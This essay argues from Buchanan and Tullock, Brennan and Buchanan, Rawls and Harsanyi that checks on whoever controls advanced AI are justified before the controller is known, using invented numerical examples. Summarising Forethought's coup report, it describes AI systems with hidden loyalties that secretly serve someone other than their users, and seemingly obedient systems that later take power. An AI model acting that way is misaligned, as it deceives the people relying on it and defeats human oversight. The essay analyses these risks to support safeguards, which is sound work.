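# Justifying limits on whoever controls advanced AI before the controller is known

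## The question and the argument in outline

A handful of companies build the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) systems, and a few people at the top of each company decide what its systems do. Governments can regulate these companies, buy from them or try to take them over. If AI comes to do most of the work for which armies, ministries and firms now need people, whoever directs it will hold an unusual kind of power, because soldiers and officials can refuse orders that a machine built to obey would carry out. Several writers therefore want checks in place before that happens. A check is any rule or institution that limits what the holder of this power can do without the agreement or knowledge of others, such as an outside audit or a requirement that several officials approve an order before AI systems act on it.

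Anyone who proposes limits on whoever controls advanced AI should justify them to the people they would bind. A company that leads the field through good engineering, or a government that won its election, can fairly ask why it should accept restraints designed with a usurper in mind. One argument is that nobody yet knows who will control advanced AI, and people who do not know this would agree to limits on the eventual controller, because it may well be somebody else. The reasoning is older than AI. The economists James Buchanan and Gordon Tullock used a version of it to explain how self-interested people could agree on a constitution, and the philosopher John Rawls built a theory of justice on an imagined choice by people who do not know who they are.

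### Who could be in control

Controlling an AI system means deciding what its developers train it to do, whose instructions take priority when they conflict, who may use the strongest version, and how much computing power each user gets. The controller is the person, company or government that can direct what the most capable systems do. A contender is a company, government or leader with a real chance of becoming the controller.

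*AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a report by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar for the AI strategy research institute Forethought, identifies leaders of the top AI projects, heads of state and military officials as the people most likely to use AI to seize power. All of them would start with existing authority. A chief executive has wide power over a company's staff and computers, and can ask for unrestricted use of its best systems, citing productivity. A head of state is often the formal commander of the armed forces and, like a senior officer, can demand access by citing national security.

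Some contenders agree that they belong on the list. Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, wrote in January 2026 that AI companies are themselves a tier of risk. In a passage quoted in Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026), he said they have large datacentres, the most advanced models, the greatest expertise in using them, and in some cases daily contact with tens or hundreds of millions of users. A month later, Fortune (2026) reported him saying that there is "a certain randomness" to how a few people end up leading such companies, and that the concentration of power made him at least somewhat uncomfortable.

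Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had stayed within a few months of each other in the AI race for a couple of years when Ajeya Cotra wrote *Could a company overpower nations?* (2026). Cotra worries that once AI does most of the research that improves AI, a lead of a few months could turn into a very large difference in capability, and perhaps into a decisive advantage, meaning a lead big enough to let its holder overpower or ignore everyone else.

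Governments may also end up controlling advanced AI, either instead of companies or alongside them. Stead and Hobbs, in *Defining Extreme AI-driven Power Concentration*, treat the recent dispute between Anthropic and the US Department of War as a warning of how these risks will appear. *Paths to extreme power concentration* (2026), signed "nonplus", gives about a 23% chance that fewer than 25 people end up controlling the future, supposing that AI far beyond human ability arrives this century and reliably does what its controllers intend. Most of that risk involves a head of government. The two largest routes are an autocracy that overtakes the democracies in AI and an elected leader who teams up with a leading AI company. Routes in which a company leader acts without a head of government add up to only about 8%, mainly because the company's own government can see the danger coming and has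 the means to stop it. The author says these are largely gut estimates with wide ranges, and I would not rely on the second digit, but they do spread the risk over several quite different kinds of controller.

### Why power has needed people

Rulers have always depended on large numbers of soldiers to fight, civil servants to carry out policy, and workers to produce what the state spends. According to Forethought, this holds even for dictators, and it spreads power through society whether or not anyone intends it to. In episode 46 of the podcast AXRP, Davidson gave the example of officers in Ghana who took power in a coup but met such widespread discontent that they eventually handed the country back to a more democratic government. They had the guns, but the country could not function well without the cooperation of the rest of society.

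The same dependence limits leaders who dismantle a democracy from within. They need supporters, and supporters need a justification they can believe in, so the leaders cannot grab power too brazenly. Large undertakings of any kind have also needed many willing people. Hadshar notes in *Extreme power concentration* that the Manhattan Project employed 130,000 people at its peak and that Amazon needs 1.5 million to run. An organiser with a sufficiently capable AI workforce could do without most of those people, and so would not have to convince them that the project is at least acceptable.

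*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) makes a broader claim about the same dependence. It argues that economies and states have served human interests only because they needed human participation, and that if machines replace that participation, the incentive to look after people weakens even if nobody is plotting anything. The paper is concerned with people in general slowly losing influence. The Forethought report instead deals with a small group, or one person, using AI to seize a state, and describes three developments that would make this easier.

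**Loyalty to one leader.** An institution could replace its staff with AI systems that put a single person's instructions first. Human staff can refuse an illegal order, leak it to a newspaper or go on strike, and each of these has stopped or slowed would-be autocrats. A leader whose soldiers and officials were all such systems would face none of this resistance, and could later discard even the allies who had helped. The authors do not expect this kind of obedience by default, since there will be pressure to make AI follow the law. But leaders will have their own reasons to push for it, and it is hard to specify where obedience should stop because they also hold legitimate authority.

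An AI system with a hidden loyalty could appear to serve the institution that uses it while working for someone else, as a human spy does. A conspiracy among people needs recruits, and any recruit may reveal the plot. With hidden loyalties, the plotter needs no recruits at the institution, because the people who rely on the systems don't know whom the systems really serve. According to the report, company executives are the most likely source of this danger.

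A few people could have exclusive access to AI that surpasses top human experts in strategy, persuasion, cyber operations or weapons design, while everyone else has only much weaker systems. They would no longer have to win over the generals, advisers and scientists whose skills a seizure of power used to require, and their opponents would be less able to resist. The authors reason that if everyone had comparable systems, the various parties could keep each other in check.

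The argument assumes AI much more capable than any that existed when the report came out in April 2025. It does not assume that only one project leads the field, or that the country is a democracy. It also does not depend on researchers learning how to make AI do what people intend, because a plotter might use systems that only seem obedient and succeed for a while before the systems took power themselves. The report proposes safeguards against this threat, ranging from rules on AI behaviour to wider sharing of access and authority.

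### Before and after the draw

Suppose four people will share a cake by drawing lots for the slices. They can cut it into equal quarters, or into one slice of a half and three of a sixth each. The average slice is a quarter either way, but the uneven cut gives each person a three in four chance of getting only a sixth. Someone who would mind getting a small slice more than they would enjoy getting a large one prefers equal quarters. If all four feel that way, they can agree on equal quarters before the draw without arguing about who deserves what, because they are all in the same position.

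Suppose instead that they draw first and discuss the cutting afterwards. Whoever drew the half would get less from a switch to quarters, so that person has no selfish reason to agree to it.

An *ex ante* justification defends a rule by what people have reason to accept before they know how it will affect them. One example is defending the equal cut by what each person had reason to accept before the draw. Judging a rule *ex post* means judging it after the outcome, when everybody knows their place in it. The two judgements can differ. For example, the equal cut is bad ex post for the holder of the big slice, even though that person had good reason to want an equal cut ex ante.

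Timing also affects which agreements people can reach. Forethought's *Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* (2026) uses the example of insurance against lightning. A homeowner and an insurer can both gain from signing a contract before lightning strikes the house. After the strike, they can't reach an agreement because the insurer knows it would only lose.

### The five steps

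The 2025 report compresses its version of the argument into a sentence. Behind a veil of ignorance, Forethought says, "even the most powerful leaders have good reason to support strong protections" to stop anyone from seizing power in this way. Spelled out, and carried through to a conclusion about justification, the argument goes like this:

1. Nobody knows who the controller will be.
2. Each person would lose more under an unchecked controller than they could expect to gain from the chance of being one.
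3. So each person would accept checks on whoever wins.
4. What everyone would accept under fair ignorance is justified to everyone.
5. So the checks are justified now.

Step 1 is empirical. It is a claim about the present state of the contest, and it could stop being true.

Step 2 is also empirical, but it depends on people's values as well as their prospects. Let *p* be a person's chance of becoming the controller, *G* what they would gain by ruling without checks, and *L* what they would lose by living under someone else who did, with both measured against a world in which checks bind the winner. Step 2 is the claim that (1 − *p*) × *L* is greater than *p* × *G*. For a contender with one chance in ten, that holds unless the gain is at least nine times the loss. For nearly everyone else, *p* is close to zero and the gain hardly matters. The contenders are therefore the people who need persuading,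 and Hadshar argues to them directly that most powerful people today have an interest in preventing extreme concentration of power, since they might otherwise lose out to their rivals. The size of *L* depends on how bad and how lasting unchecked control would be. According to the Forethought report, a coup leader could stay in power indefinitely, and a coup in the country with the best AI could end in control over the rest of the world.

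Step 3 moves from what is in people's interest to what they would accept. It can be read as an empirical prediction about what actual leaders would sign, or as a claim about what they have reason to sign. The second reading belongs to the theory of rational choice and requires the assumption that people in this position should decide based on their expected gains and losses.

Step 4 is a moral claim, which no fact about AI could establish. It assumes that hypothetical consent, the agreement people would give under stated conditions whether or not they have ever given it, can justify a limit to the person who has to live with it. The word "fair" also involves a moral judgement about which kinds of ignorance count. The ignorance in step 1 is real but partial. Contenders know who they are and have some idea of how well they are doing, whereas the people in Rawls's thought experiment know neither.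 Constitutional economists call this partial ignorance a veil of uncertainty, a term that describes the situation of the AI companies and governments better than the report's own phrase does.

The Forethought paper does not include step 4. It presents the shared interest in protection as a cause for hope, because powerful actors may keep each other in check if a broad consensus forms today that no small group should be able to seize power. This prediction about motives needs only the first three steps. The further claim, that a controller who later objects has no just complaint, comes from the social contract tradition.

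Step 5 is a moral conclusion that includes a factual claim about timing. It applies the principle in step 4 to the checks in step 3, and the word "now" adds that people don't yet know who will control advanced AI. Forethought's *Should we make grand deals about post-AGI outcomes?* suggests that the start of very rapid, AI-driven progress may be the last period in which people share that kind of ignorance about some crucial and long-lasting outcomes. Deals made before the ignorance ends tend to reflect mutual benefit, while later deals tend to reflect bargaining power.

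## How people choose rules when they cannot foresee their own position

People who want opposite things can still agree on how to settle their disagreements. Two neighbours may disagree on every item on a town council's agenda and still accept that the council decides by vote, even when a vote goes against them. Economists use the term "constitutional choice" for choosing the rules by which later decisions will be made. In *The Calculus of Consent* (1962), Buchanan and Tullock asked which rules a self-interested person would choose at that stage. Their answer gives a way to work out how strong a check on power people would accept before they know whom it will bind.

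### Two costs of deciding together

Buchanan and Tullock look at a group decision from one member's point of view and count two kinds of cost. External costs are the harms the member suffers from other people's actions, which the member cannot control. Decision costs are the time and effort the member spends reaching agreement. Both depend on how many people must agree before the group acts.

External costs fall as the number of people who must agree rises. *A Generalized Economic Theory of Constitutions*, the book's sixth chapter, starts with an extreme rule under which any single member can commit the whole group. In a town that pays for road repairs out of a property tax and lets any resident order them, each resident would get the whole benefit of a new surface outside their front door but pay only a small share of the bill. Residents would therefore order too many repairs and pay for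 one another's. If two residents had to agree, fewer wasteful orders would get through, and if three had to agree, even fewer would. Once everyone has to agree, the expected external cost is zero, because nobody will consent to an action that leaves them worse off.

Decision costs, by contrast, rise as a rule requires more people to agree, slowly at first and then steeply. When a rule requires only a few people out of many, the others can ignore a member who asks for too much and turn to somebody else. Near unanimity there is nobody else to turn to, so each member can withhold consent until offered most of what the agreement is worth. Buchanan and Tullock concede in *The Costs of Decision-Making* that dictatorship has the lowest decision costs of any rule, and they think the idea that dictatorships are efficient is true to this extent.

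A rational member picks the rule that minimizes the combined burden of harm and haggling. This means raising the number of required signatures until the extra haggling from one more would outweigh the harm it prevented.

If bargaining took no time or effort, people would always choose to require unanimity. *The Rule of Unanimity* explains that this would not cause paralysis, because any change that did more good than harm could win everyone's consent with the right payments. Suppose smoke from a factory dirties the houses around it. If the damage exceeds the price of a filter, the householders can pay the owner to install one, and everybody gains. The only reason to accept rules under which one will sometimes lose is that bargaining does take time and effort.

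This reasoning does not favour a simple majority. A 51% threshold would be special only if one of the two cost curves bent sharply at the halfway mark, and Buchanan and Tullock put the burden of proof on anyone who thinks one does. They expect people to want several rules, with the most demanding ones for decisions that could take away a person's property or basic rights. For example, some towns let the owners of 20% of the nearby property block a change in how a plot may be used, so a change in effect needs the consent of the owners of 80%.

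### Ten overseers

This example uses invented numbers to illustrate the model. A company has ten overseers for its most capable AI system, and *k* of them must approve each high-stakes use. A person who does not know whether these decisions will help or hurt them faces an external cost of 100(1 − *k*/10)² and a decision cost of 40(*k*/10)³.

| Approvals needed (*k*) | External cost | Decision cost | Total | Total if external cost triples | Total if decision cost triples |
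|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 81.0 | 0.0 | 81.0 | 243.0 | 81.1 |
| 4 | 36.0 | 2.6 | 38.6 | 110.6 | 43.7 |
| 5 | 25.0 | 5.0 | 30.0 | 80.0 | **40.0** |
| 6 | 16.0 | 8.6 | 24.6 | 56.6 | 41.9 |
| 7 | 9.0 | 13.7 | **22.7** | 40.7 | 50.2 |
| 8 | 4.0 | 20.5 | 24.5 | 32.5 | 65.4 |
| 9 | 1.0 | 29.2 | 30.2 | **32.2** | 88.5 |
| 10 | 0.0 | 40.0 | 40.0 | 40.0 | 120.0 |

With the original costs, the best rule requires seven approvals out of ten. Unanimity would eliminate the remaining external cost, but it would take so much haggling that it would be worse than requiring only five approvals.

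Tripling the external cost moves the best rule to nine approvals. The higher cost represents uses that nobody can easily undo, such as giving AI systems command of troops or changing whose orders they obey. Eight approvals do almost as well as nine, and no real estimate of these costs would be good enough to choose between them, so only the direction of the shift carries over to real cases.

Tripling only the decision cost lowers the best rule to five approvals. This represents cases where delay does the damage, such as when an AI system could stop a cyberattack already under way but the seventh overseer is asleep. Requiring only five approvals raises each person's external cost from 9 to 25, which they accept because waiting would be worse. A controller who wants fewer limits therefore has a motive to call everything urgent, so any faster procedure for urgent cases needs a definition of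 urgency that the controller cannot rewrite.

If both costs triple, the answer is still seven, because only the ratio between them matters. High stakes therefore justify stricter approval for AI only if the harm from misuse grows by a larger factor than the cost of waiting.

Buchanan and Tullock also compare the best collective rule with not deciding an activity collectively at all. The nearest equivalent for the overseers is to forbid the use altogether. If going without the use would cost our person 28, it is worth having under a rule of six, seven or eight approvals. With five or fewer, they are too exposed, and with nine or ten, reaching agreement takes too much haggling. For a use with triple the external cost, even the best rule costs them 32, so they would rather ban it.

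In the top row of the table, one approval means that any of the ten can give the go-ahead alone, whereas a dictatorship gives all the power to one particular person. Buchanan and Tullock treat these cases separately. Someone who expects to be the dictator expects no external costs, and even the governed may do better than under the any-person rule, because a single roads commissioner would order fewer repairs than a town where every resident could order them. The two curves therefore do not directly describe life under a single controller of AI. Buchanan came closer to that case two decades later, in a book with the economist Geoffrey Brennan.

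### The veil of uncertainty

Brennan and Buchanan argue in *The Reason of Rules* (1985) that everyday politics is full of conflict because people can see how each proposal would affect them. A dairy farmer knows that a cut in milk price supports will cost money, and fights it. The same farmer might support a rule barring the government from interfering with any price, because it would also lower the prices of things farmers buy, and the net effect is hard to work out.

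The more general and durable a rule is, the harder it is for people to tell how it will affect them. A general rule covers many cases, and a person will gain in some and lose in others. A durable rule stays in force for years, during which jobs, fortunes and alliances change. This creates a veil of uncertainty. Brennan and Buchanan argue that the veil makes agreement more likely, because people who cannot foresee their own position look for arrangements they could tolerate from any position.

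Brennan and Buchanan illustrate this with a lottery. A community could pick one member at random, with every citizen having the same chance, and let that person decide who goes to prison and for how long. Brennan and Buchanan think people would almost surely reject the scheme, since they could lose far more under somebody else's arbitrary power than they could expect to gain from holding it. The calculation is the same as for the contender with one chance in ten, but the odds are longer. In a community of a thousand, the scheme would be worth accepting only if being the jailer were at least 999 times as good as living under one was bad.

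The citizens know who they are, keep their existing aims, and reject the lottery out of self-interest. They may also care about other people, but the argument does not depend on it. In the book's preface, Brennan and Buchanan describe two ways out of social conflict. One is for people to become morally better, which has a dubious record. The other is to take people as they are and limit what they may do to each other.

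For AI, this suggests that contenders could more readily accept a check if they cannot predict how it will affect them. A law that names one company will be opposed by that company, which knows exactly what it stands to lose. It is much harder for anyone to predict who would gain or lose from a rule that covers every developer, public or private, whose systems pass some level of capability in the next thirty years. But general wording is not enough if only one company is near the threshold, because that company will know the rule is effectively about it.

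Real uncertainty may also be too limited to lead people to choose impartial rules. Loren Lomasky raises this problem in Liberty Matters' *James Buchanan as Political Philosopher*. People often know quite precisely how new rules would affect them. For example, they know which generation they belong to, so they can tell who would pay for a reform of public pensions. In the AI race, the same problem arises with front-runners, who can see that they are ahead.

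### Designing for a bad controller

Brennan and Buchanan argue that decent leaders need limits as well as tyrants. They reason that people have different interests and values, which politics has to reconcile, and that a leader's sincere view of the public good is still only the leader's view. They devote a chapter to the picture of politics that they think leads many people to restrain tyrants but trust decent leaders. In that picture, leaders and their advisers look for the public good much as scientists look for the truth, and people who disagree are simply mistaken. Limits on government then seem as foolish as a rule that forbids scientists to investigate certain questions. A company that wants no limits on what it does with powerful AI because it means to benefit humanity is relying on the picture they criticise.

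*Modeling the Individual for Constitutional Analysis*, the book's fourth chapter, recommends that whoever designs rules should adopt the working assumption that power-holders are self-interested. It compares this to hiring a builder. A sensible customer checks the builder's reputation and hires only someone who seems honest. Neither the customer nor the customer's lawyer believes the builder is a crook, but the lawyer drafts the contract as though the builder were one, because a contract exists to cover that possibility.

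The idea goes back at least to the eighteenth century. In *Of the Independency of Parliament*, Hume endorsed the maxim that in designing a constitution "every man ought to be supposed a knave", though he found it strange that this should be true in politics and false in fact. He explained this by how people behave in groups. Concern for their honour restrains individuals, but a party member can count on the party's approval for whatever serves the party, and soon learns to despise opponents' complaints. Voting makes this worse, since a selfish majority decides for the whole assembly. These reasons apply well to the leadership of a company or a ruling party, but less well to one person acting alone. Hume also observed that single rulers differ so much in ambition and ability that the same power may be too great for one and too little for another, so nobody can fix the right amount in advance.

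Brennan and Buchanan quote Hume's maxim, but their main argument for it requires only that harm grow faster than the misconduct that causes it, not that anyone behave worse in office. In their example, half of all monopolists charge the most profitable price and the other half charge the competitive price. Under standard assumptions, the loss to society rises with the square of the distance from the competitive output, so a monopolist who behaved like the average, halfway between the two groups, would do a quarter of the damage of one charging the most profitable price. But the average damage is half, because half of the monopolists do the full damage and half do none. Anyone who estimated the loss from average behaviour would therefore get half the true figure and choose rules that were too weak.

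A designer who plans for the average AI controller can greatly underestimate the expected harm if harm grows faster than the power used. As an invented example, suppose a controller who uses *x* units of power against other people's wishes causes harm of *x*². Nine out of ten possible controllers are fairly decent and use 1 unit, while the tenth uses 10. Average use is 1.9 units, so the designer would expect harm of 1.9², or about 3.6. The true expected harm is 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 100 = 10.9, and the bad controller accounts for 92% of it. If harm were proportional to the power used, that controller would account for 53%.

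If better AI doubles the available power, the bad controller uses 20 units while the decent ones still use 1. Expected harm then rises to 40.9, almost four times its previous level, even though nine in ten controllers behave as before. A contender's good record is therefore weak evidence that creating the position of controller is safe.

The chance of getting a bad controller may also be higher than one in ten. Brennan and Buchanan point out that if a government auctions a monopoly, the highest bidders will include whoever means to exploit it most. Positions of power likewise attract the people who value power most, and they often want to change how others live. If the chance of a bad controller is one in five, expected harm in the original example nearly doubles, to 20.8.

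How far this argument holds depends on how harm grows as the controller becomes more selfish. Brennan and Buchanan derive increasing harm from ordinary demand. People who have to cut back first give up what they value least, so each further loss hurts more. Something similar seems plausible under an overbearing controller, who might first take away some conveniences and later people's liberty. But harm must level off eventually, once people have nothing left to lose. If a moderately selfish controller would already do most of the possible damage, the case for checks would rest on the typical controller rather than on rare, extremely selfish ones. Kogelmann (2015) goes further in *Modeling the individual for constitutional choice*, arguing that every existing defence of the self-interested model fails, including this one from increasing harm.

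A second weakness is that strict rules also stop good rulers from doing good things. Brennan and Buchanan admit this about a proposed requirement to balance the US federal budget, which might constrain a far-sighted politician in a recession. With AI, strict rules could similarly slow the development of useful systems, and this drawback should be weighed against their benefits.

### When distrust does damage

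The economist Bruno Frey objected to the whole tradition because rules that treat people as crooks might turn them into crooks. Frey (1997) argues in *A Constitution for Knaves Crowds Out Civic Virtues* that distrustful laws can destroy the goodwill towards the state that makes citizens and politicians behave well without compulsion. Frey, Stutzer and Benz (2001) direct the objection at both of the usual reasons for strict constitutions, that unconstrained people act like knaves and that bad behaviour does disproportionate harm. In an AI company, engineers who now report anything that troubles them, because they care, might respond to monitoring and penalties by reporting only what the regulations list.

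Frey and a co-author surveyed laboratory and field studies and found that outside intervention sometimes weakens people's own motivation and sometimes strengthens it. In a laboratory experiment on contracts, Bohnet, Frey and Steffen Huck found that people kept their agreements when enforcement was weak and when it was strong, but not when it was in between. AI companies are a long way from a laboratory game, but if the result carries over to them, the worst kind of check would be one strong enough to replace trust but too weak to stop anybody.

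Frey holds that a viable constitution must still be strict enough to deter exploitation, while conveying basic trust in citizens and politicians, so the disagreement is about how much constraint to impose and how. The builder in the earlier example has no reason to feel insulted by a contract that every customer signs with every builder. Likewise, whoever controls advanced AI has no reason to feel insulted by checks that bind all controllers alike and were in place before anyone gained control.

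People may also need protection from others' bad conduct in order to behave well. Brennan and Buchanan describe a game in which acting selfishly gains a player one dollar if the other player cooperates and twenty dollars if the other is selfish too. A mildly altruistic player, who values a dollar in the other's pocket at ten cents, will cooperate only if they expect about 90% of the people they meet to do the same. A selfish minority can therefore lead everyone to act selfishly, and a rule that restrains the minority makes it reasonable for the rest to cooperate. An AI company that would gladly take more care if its rivals did too is in a similar position.

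In the controller example, a check that prevents anyone from using more than 5 units of power against others reduces expected harm from 10.9 to 3.4. Crowding out would cancel that gain only if distrust led decent controllers to use three times as much power against others as before, or turned enough of them bad to raise the share of bad controllers from 10% to 41%. Effects that large seem unlikely to me, but the calculation assumes that the check holds. If it failed to restrain a bad controller and also made decent ones behave worse, it would only add to the expected harm.

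### One decision or many

In Buchanan and Tullock's account, a citizen can accept losing a vote because there will be other votes, and their calculation explicitly relies on this. At the constitutional stage, a person expects a long series of separate decisions and cannot predict which side they will be on in each. They can therefore weigh their losses in some decisions against their own gains in others, rather than against a stranger's gains.

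Repetition greatly changes what people risk. Suppose that in each round one person out of ten, picked at random, gains 9 and the other nine lose 1 each, so the average result is zero. After a hundred rounds, with a fresh draw each time, almost everybody's average per round is close to zero. The standard deviation of that average, which measures its typical distance from zero, is 0.3, compared with 3 after one round. People facing a hundred rounds therefore hardly need to worry about the unequal prizes.

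Control of AI might be settled in a single round. If the winner gains a decisive advantage and keeps it, the losers have no later chance to recover, so anyone who fears a large loss has a stronger reason to want checks beforehand. But permanent control also removes one of the winner's motives for restraint. A governing party has reason to respect the opposition's rights if it expects to be in opposition one day, and a permanent controller would not expect this.

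Buchanan and Tullock acknowledged that their model has little relevance to a society split into lasting blocs, one of which already has the upper hand. Members of a group who know that it is dominant would never share power on economic grounds alone. They added that the problem should not be exaggerated, because some movement between groups is enough to keep coalitions from becoming permanent. A decisive advantage could end that movement.

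They also list the conditions under which a self-interested person would back rules rigged in their own favour. The person must be able to foresee which issues will come up, and everyone else must agree to the rules. Ordinary constitutions are fairly safe on both counts, since nobody can predict decades of politics and the intended victims would refuse. The contest over AI is less safe because one issue outweighs the rest and everybody can already name it. The intended victims can still block a rigged constitution, but a front-runner may want no constitution because they expect to win without one.

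The model fits better when several parties share control and make repeated decisions. *Constitutional governance for societies of AI agents in the built environment* (Ghoroghi, 2026) applies Buchanan and Tullock's distinction between choosing rules and choosing within them to AI systems that act for tenants, owners and operators in the same building. Those parties bargain repeatedly over heating and tariffs, and one that loses a decision may well win a later one. A board that reviews hundreds of AI uses a year could work similarly.

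Even on such a board, lasting alliances can undermine a supermajority rule. If six of the ten overseers owe their jobs to the controller and always vote accordingly, a rule of seven approvals requires the consent of just one of the four independent members, and the controller can seek out whichever is easiest to sway. The external cost of each decision then depends much less on the number of approvals required than on who appoints the overseers.

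The contest over who controls AI resembles the jailer chosen by lot more than the town with its roads, because there is one draw and the winner holds power over everybody else. The citizens' refusal doesn't require later rounds to even things out, but it does assume that they all have the same chance of becoming the jailer. A company that leads the AI race has a better chance than most of winning control.

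## What Rawls and Harsanyi would have people choose

In thought experiments by Rawls and the economist John Harsanyi, people choose rules for a society without knowing who they will be in it, so they cannot favour themselves. A company that leads the AI race would have to choose without knowing that it is ahead. The two men disagreed about how a rational person would choose in this position, and their disagreement can change which rules people would choose for the control of advanced AI.

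### The original position

Rawls called his imagined choice the original position. The people in it, whom he called the parties, must agree unanimously and permanently on principles of justice for the society they will live in. They do not know their class, wealth, race, sex, talents or religion, or even what they want from life. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Original Position*, they also know nothing particular about their society, such as its history or how rich it is. They do know general facts about economics, psychology and politics. They also know that, whatever their aims, they will need what Rawls called primary goods: rights and liberties, powers and opportunities, income and wealth, and the social conditions that let people respect themselves.

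In the original position, the chief executive of an AI company would not know that they ran a company or that their society had AI.

In *A Theory of Justice*, Rawls (1999) argues that the parties would choose two principles. The first gives everyone the same basic liberties, including freedom of conscience, speech and association, political rights, the right to own personal property, and protection from arbitrary arrest. The second allows social and economic inequalities only if everyone has a fair chance at the better positions and the inequalities benefit the worst-off as much as possible. The liberties take priority, so a society that can secure them equally may not give up any of them for greater prosperity.

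Unchecked control of advanced AI conflicts with these liberties even if the controller never mistreats anyone. People do not have equal political rights if their votes cannot remove the controller, and their freedom of speech is insecure if it lasts only as long as the controller tolerates it. Anyone who accepts Rawls's principles therefore has a reason to want checks, however they expect the controller to behave.

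It is less clear whether the principles apply to a private company. Rawls wrote them for the "basic structure" of society, meaning its main institutions, such as the constitution and the property system. *Reconstructing AI Ethics Principles* (2024) describes a disagreement about whether this includes private corporations or only institutions with legal powers of coercion. The disagreement matters for ordinary firms, but much less for a company that could overpower a state, because it would have the kind of power over people that both sides think the principles should govern.

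### Choosing by the worst outcome

Rawls mainly opposed utilitarianism, the view that society should aim for the highest total or average well-being. He argued that the parties would reject it because they would use the maximin rule, which selects the option whose worst possible outcome is best. He likened this to designing a society in which an enemy will assign you your place.

He did not recommend the rule for ordinary life. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists three conditions that he thought made it rational:

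1. People have little or no basis for estimating the odds.
2. The option with the best worst outcome is one they can live with, and they care relatively little about gaining more than it guarantees.
3. The other options have possible outcomes that they could not accept.

Control of advanced AI only partly meets Rawls's condition that people can't reliably estimate the odds. The record of past dictators may be a poor guide because they needed other people's cooperation, which a controller of advanced AI might not need. But people know something about how leaders behave when restraints weaken, and forecasters have roughly estimated how likely various routes to extreme concentration of power are. Rawls later said that this condition plays a minor role, so a rough forecast would not defeat his argument.

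Whether people could accept the guaranteed option depends on what the checks are. Most people would hardly notice the burden of an outside audit or a second signature. A rule that delayed new medicines by ten years would be harder to accept, because someone with a fatal disease would care a great deal about getting more than the guaranteed minimum.

The minimum also has to be guaranteed. Rawls assumes that the parties can rely on one another to keep the agreement, but a real check on AI may fail. The worst outcome with checks is then a controller who escapes them, which may be as bad as the worst outcome without checks. In that case, someone who applied maximin literally would see no reason to prefer fallible checks to none.

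The condition about unacceptable outcomes fits AI best. A controller whom nobody could remove might take away people's liberty, property or lives. Rawls's case for caution also relies on the parties choosing only once, and a permanent controller would make the choice about AI similarly final.

Even if all the conditions hold, maximin settles only part of the question. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that maximin stops being rational when every option already guarantees basic liberties, equal opportunities and a social minimum. Maximin can therefore support choosing a checked controller over an unchecked one. But if requiring seven approvals out of ten protects everyone's liberties as well as requiring nine does, people need another way to choose between them, such as weighing the costs that Buchanan and Tullock describe.

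### An equal chance of being anyone

In *Can the Maximin Principle Serve as a Basis for Morality?*, Harsanyi (1975) praises the original position as a way to think about justice but rejects the maximin rule. He had proposed a similar thought experiment in 1953, before Rawls first used the original position.

Harsanyi gives the example of a wealthy capitalist who prefers capitalism because he would be only a minor official under socialism. This is a personal preference. To make a moral judgement, he must choose as though he had an equal chance, 1/*n*, of being any of the *n* people in either society. Harsanyi argues that a rational person would then maximise expected utility, which is the sum of each outcome's utility multiplied by its probability. When the chances are equal, this sum is the average utility of everyone in the society, so the chooser picks the society with the higher average.

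Harsanyi gives two reasons for assuming these equal chances, which do not describe anyone's real odds of controlling AI. The first is that a person with no information should treat all possibilities as equally likely, and the second is that moral judgements should give everyone's interests equal weight. The second reason is better in the case of AI, because people do have some information about who is ahead.

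Harsanyi's chooser knows much more than Rawls's parties, since only the chooser's own identity is hidden. The chooser could know which company leads and what kind of person runs it, and might accept looser limits on a leader with a good record, which Rawls's parties cannot do. Rawls hid so much partly because an unjust society can shape what people want. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of racist preferences that develop under segregation, which a utilitarian chooser would count along with all other preferences. AI could create a similar problem if a controller used persuasive systems to make people content with being ruled, because Harsanyi's chooser might count that contentment in the controller's favour.

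Harsanyi illustrates his objection to maximin with someone in New York who has two job offers. One is a dull, badly paid job in the city, and the other is an excellent job in Chicago that requires taking a plane. Because the plane could crash, a person following maximin must take the dull job, however unlikely a crash is. By the same reasoning, nobody should ever cross a street. Harsanyi argues that anyone who follows the rule is in effect treating the worst outcome as almost certain.

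Rawls (1974) answered some of this criticism in *Some Reasons for the Maximin Criterion*. He distinguishes maximin as a standard of fair distribution from maximin as a rule for choosing under uncertainty, and says his reasons for the standard do not depend on the rule. According to Harsanyi, the same paper restricts the standard to large-scale questions. Harsanyi found this restriction an inept defence because his own examples of unfair results could easily be enlarged. For example, a whole health service might have to decide whether to give priority to the patients it could help most or to the most hopelessly ill. Control of AI is also a large-scale question, so the restriction would not rule out applying maximin to it.

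A better reply to the job example is that the parties choose only once, with all their prospects at stake. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares their caution to buying insurance, which people do without being unusually timid. Even a keen gambler would want to avoid ending up in a society that banned gambling.

### One hundred positions

An invented example shows how much the disagreement matters. A society has 100 positions, one of which is the controller of advanced AI. Without checks, the controller gets 100 units of utility, and the other 99 people get 80 each if the controller is benign and 0 each if not. With checks, everybody gets 60. Let *q* be the probability that the controller is benign.

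A person who follows maximin compares the worst outcomes, which are 0 without checks and 60 with them. So they choose checks even if *q* is 0.999, as long as a bad controller remains possible.

Harsanyi's chooser has one chance in a hundred of being the controller, so the expected utility without checks is:

(1/100) × 100 + (99/100) × 80*q* = 1 + 79.2*q*

The average without checks equals 60 when *q* is 59/79.2, or about 0.745. If *q* is 0.5, the average is 40.6, so Harsanyi's chooser would choose checks, as Rawls's parties do. If *q* is 0.9, the average is 72.3, so Harsanyi's chooser would do without them.

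The utilities already include people's dislike of risk, so adding a separate allowance for it would count it twice. Giving the world with checks a utility of 60 means that people value it as much as a 75% chance of an outcome worth 80 and a 25% chance of one worth 0. Harsanyi explains that such numbers express how much people care about different outcomes. If somebody pays $5 for one chance in a thousand of winning $1,000, the prize must matter to them at least a thousand times as much as the $5. Someone who dreads a bad controller should therefore give that outcome a lower utility and calculate in the same way.

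The table shows how the cut-off moves if one number in the example changes. Maximin still favours checks in every row, for any *q* below 1.

| Change to the example | Harsanyi's chooser wants checks if *q* is below |
|---|---|
| None | 0.745 |
| Controller gets 1,000 instead of 100 | 0.631 |
| Everyone gets 50 with checks instead of 60 | 0.619 |
| Everyone gets 70 with checks instead of 60 | 0.871 |
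| A bad controller leaves the others with 20 instead of 0 | 0.660 |
| A bad controller leaves the others with −100 instead of 0 | 0.887 |

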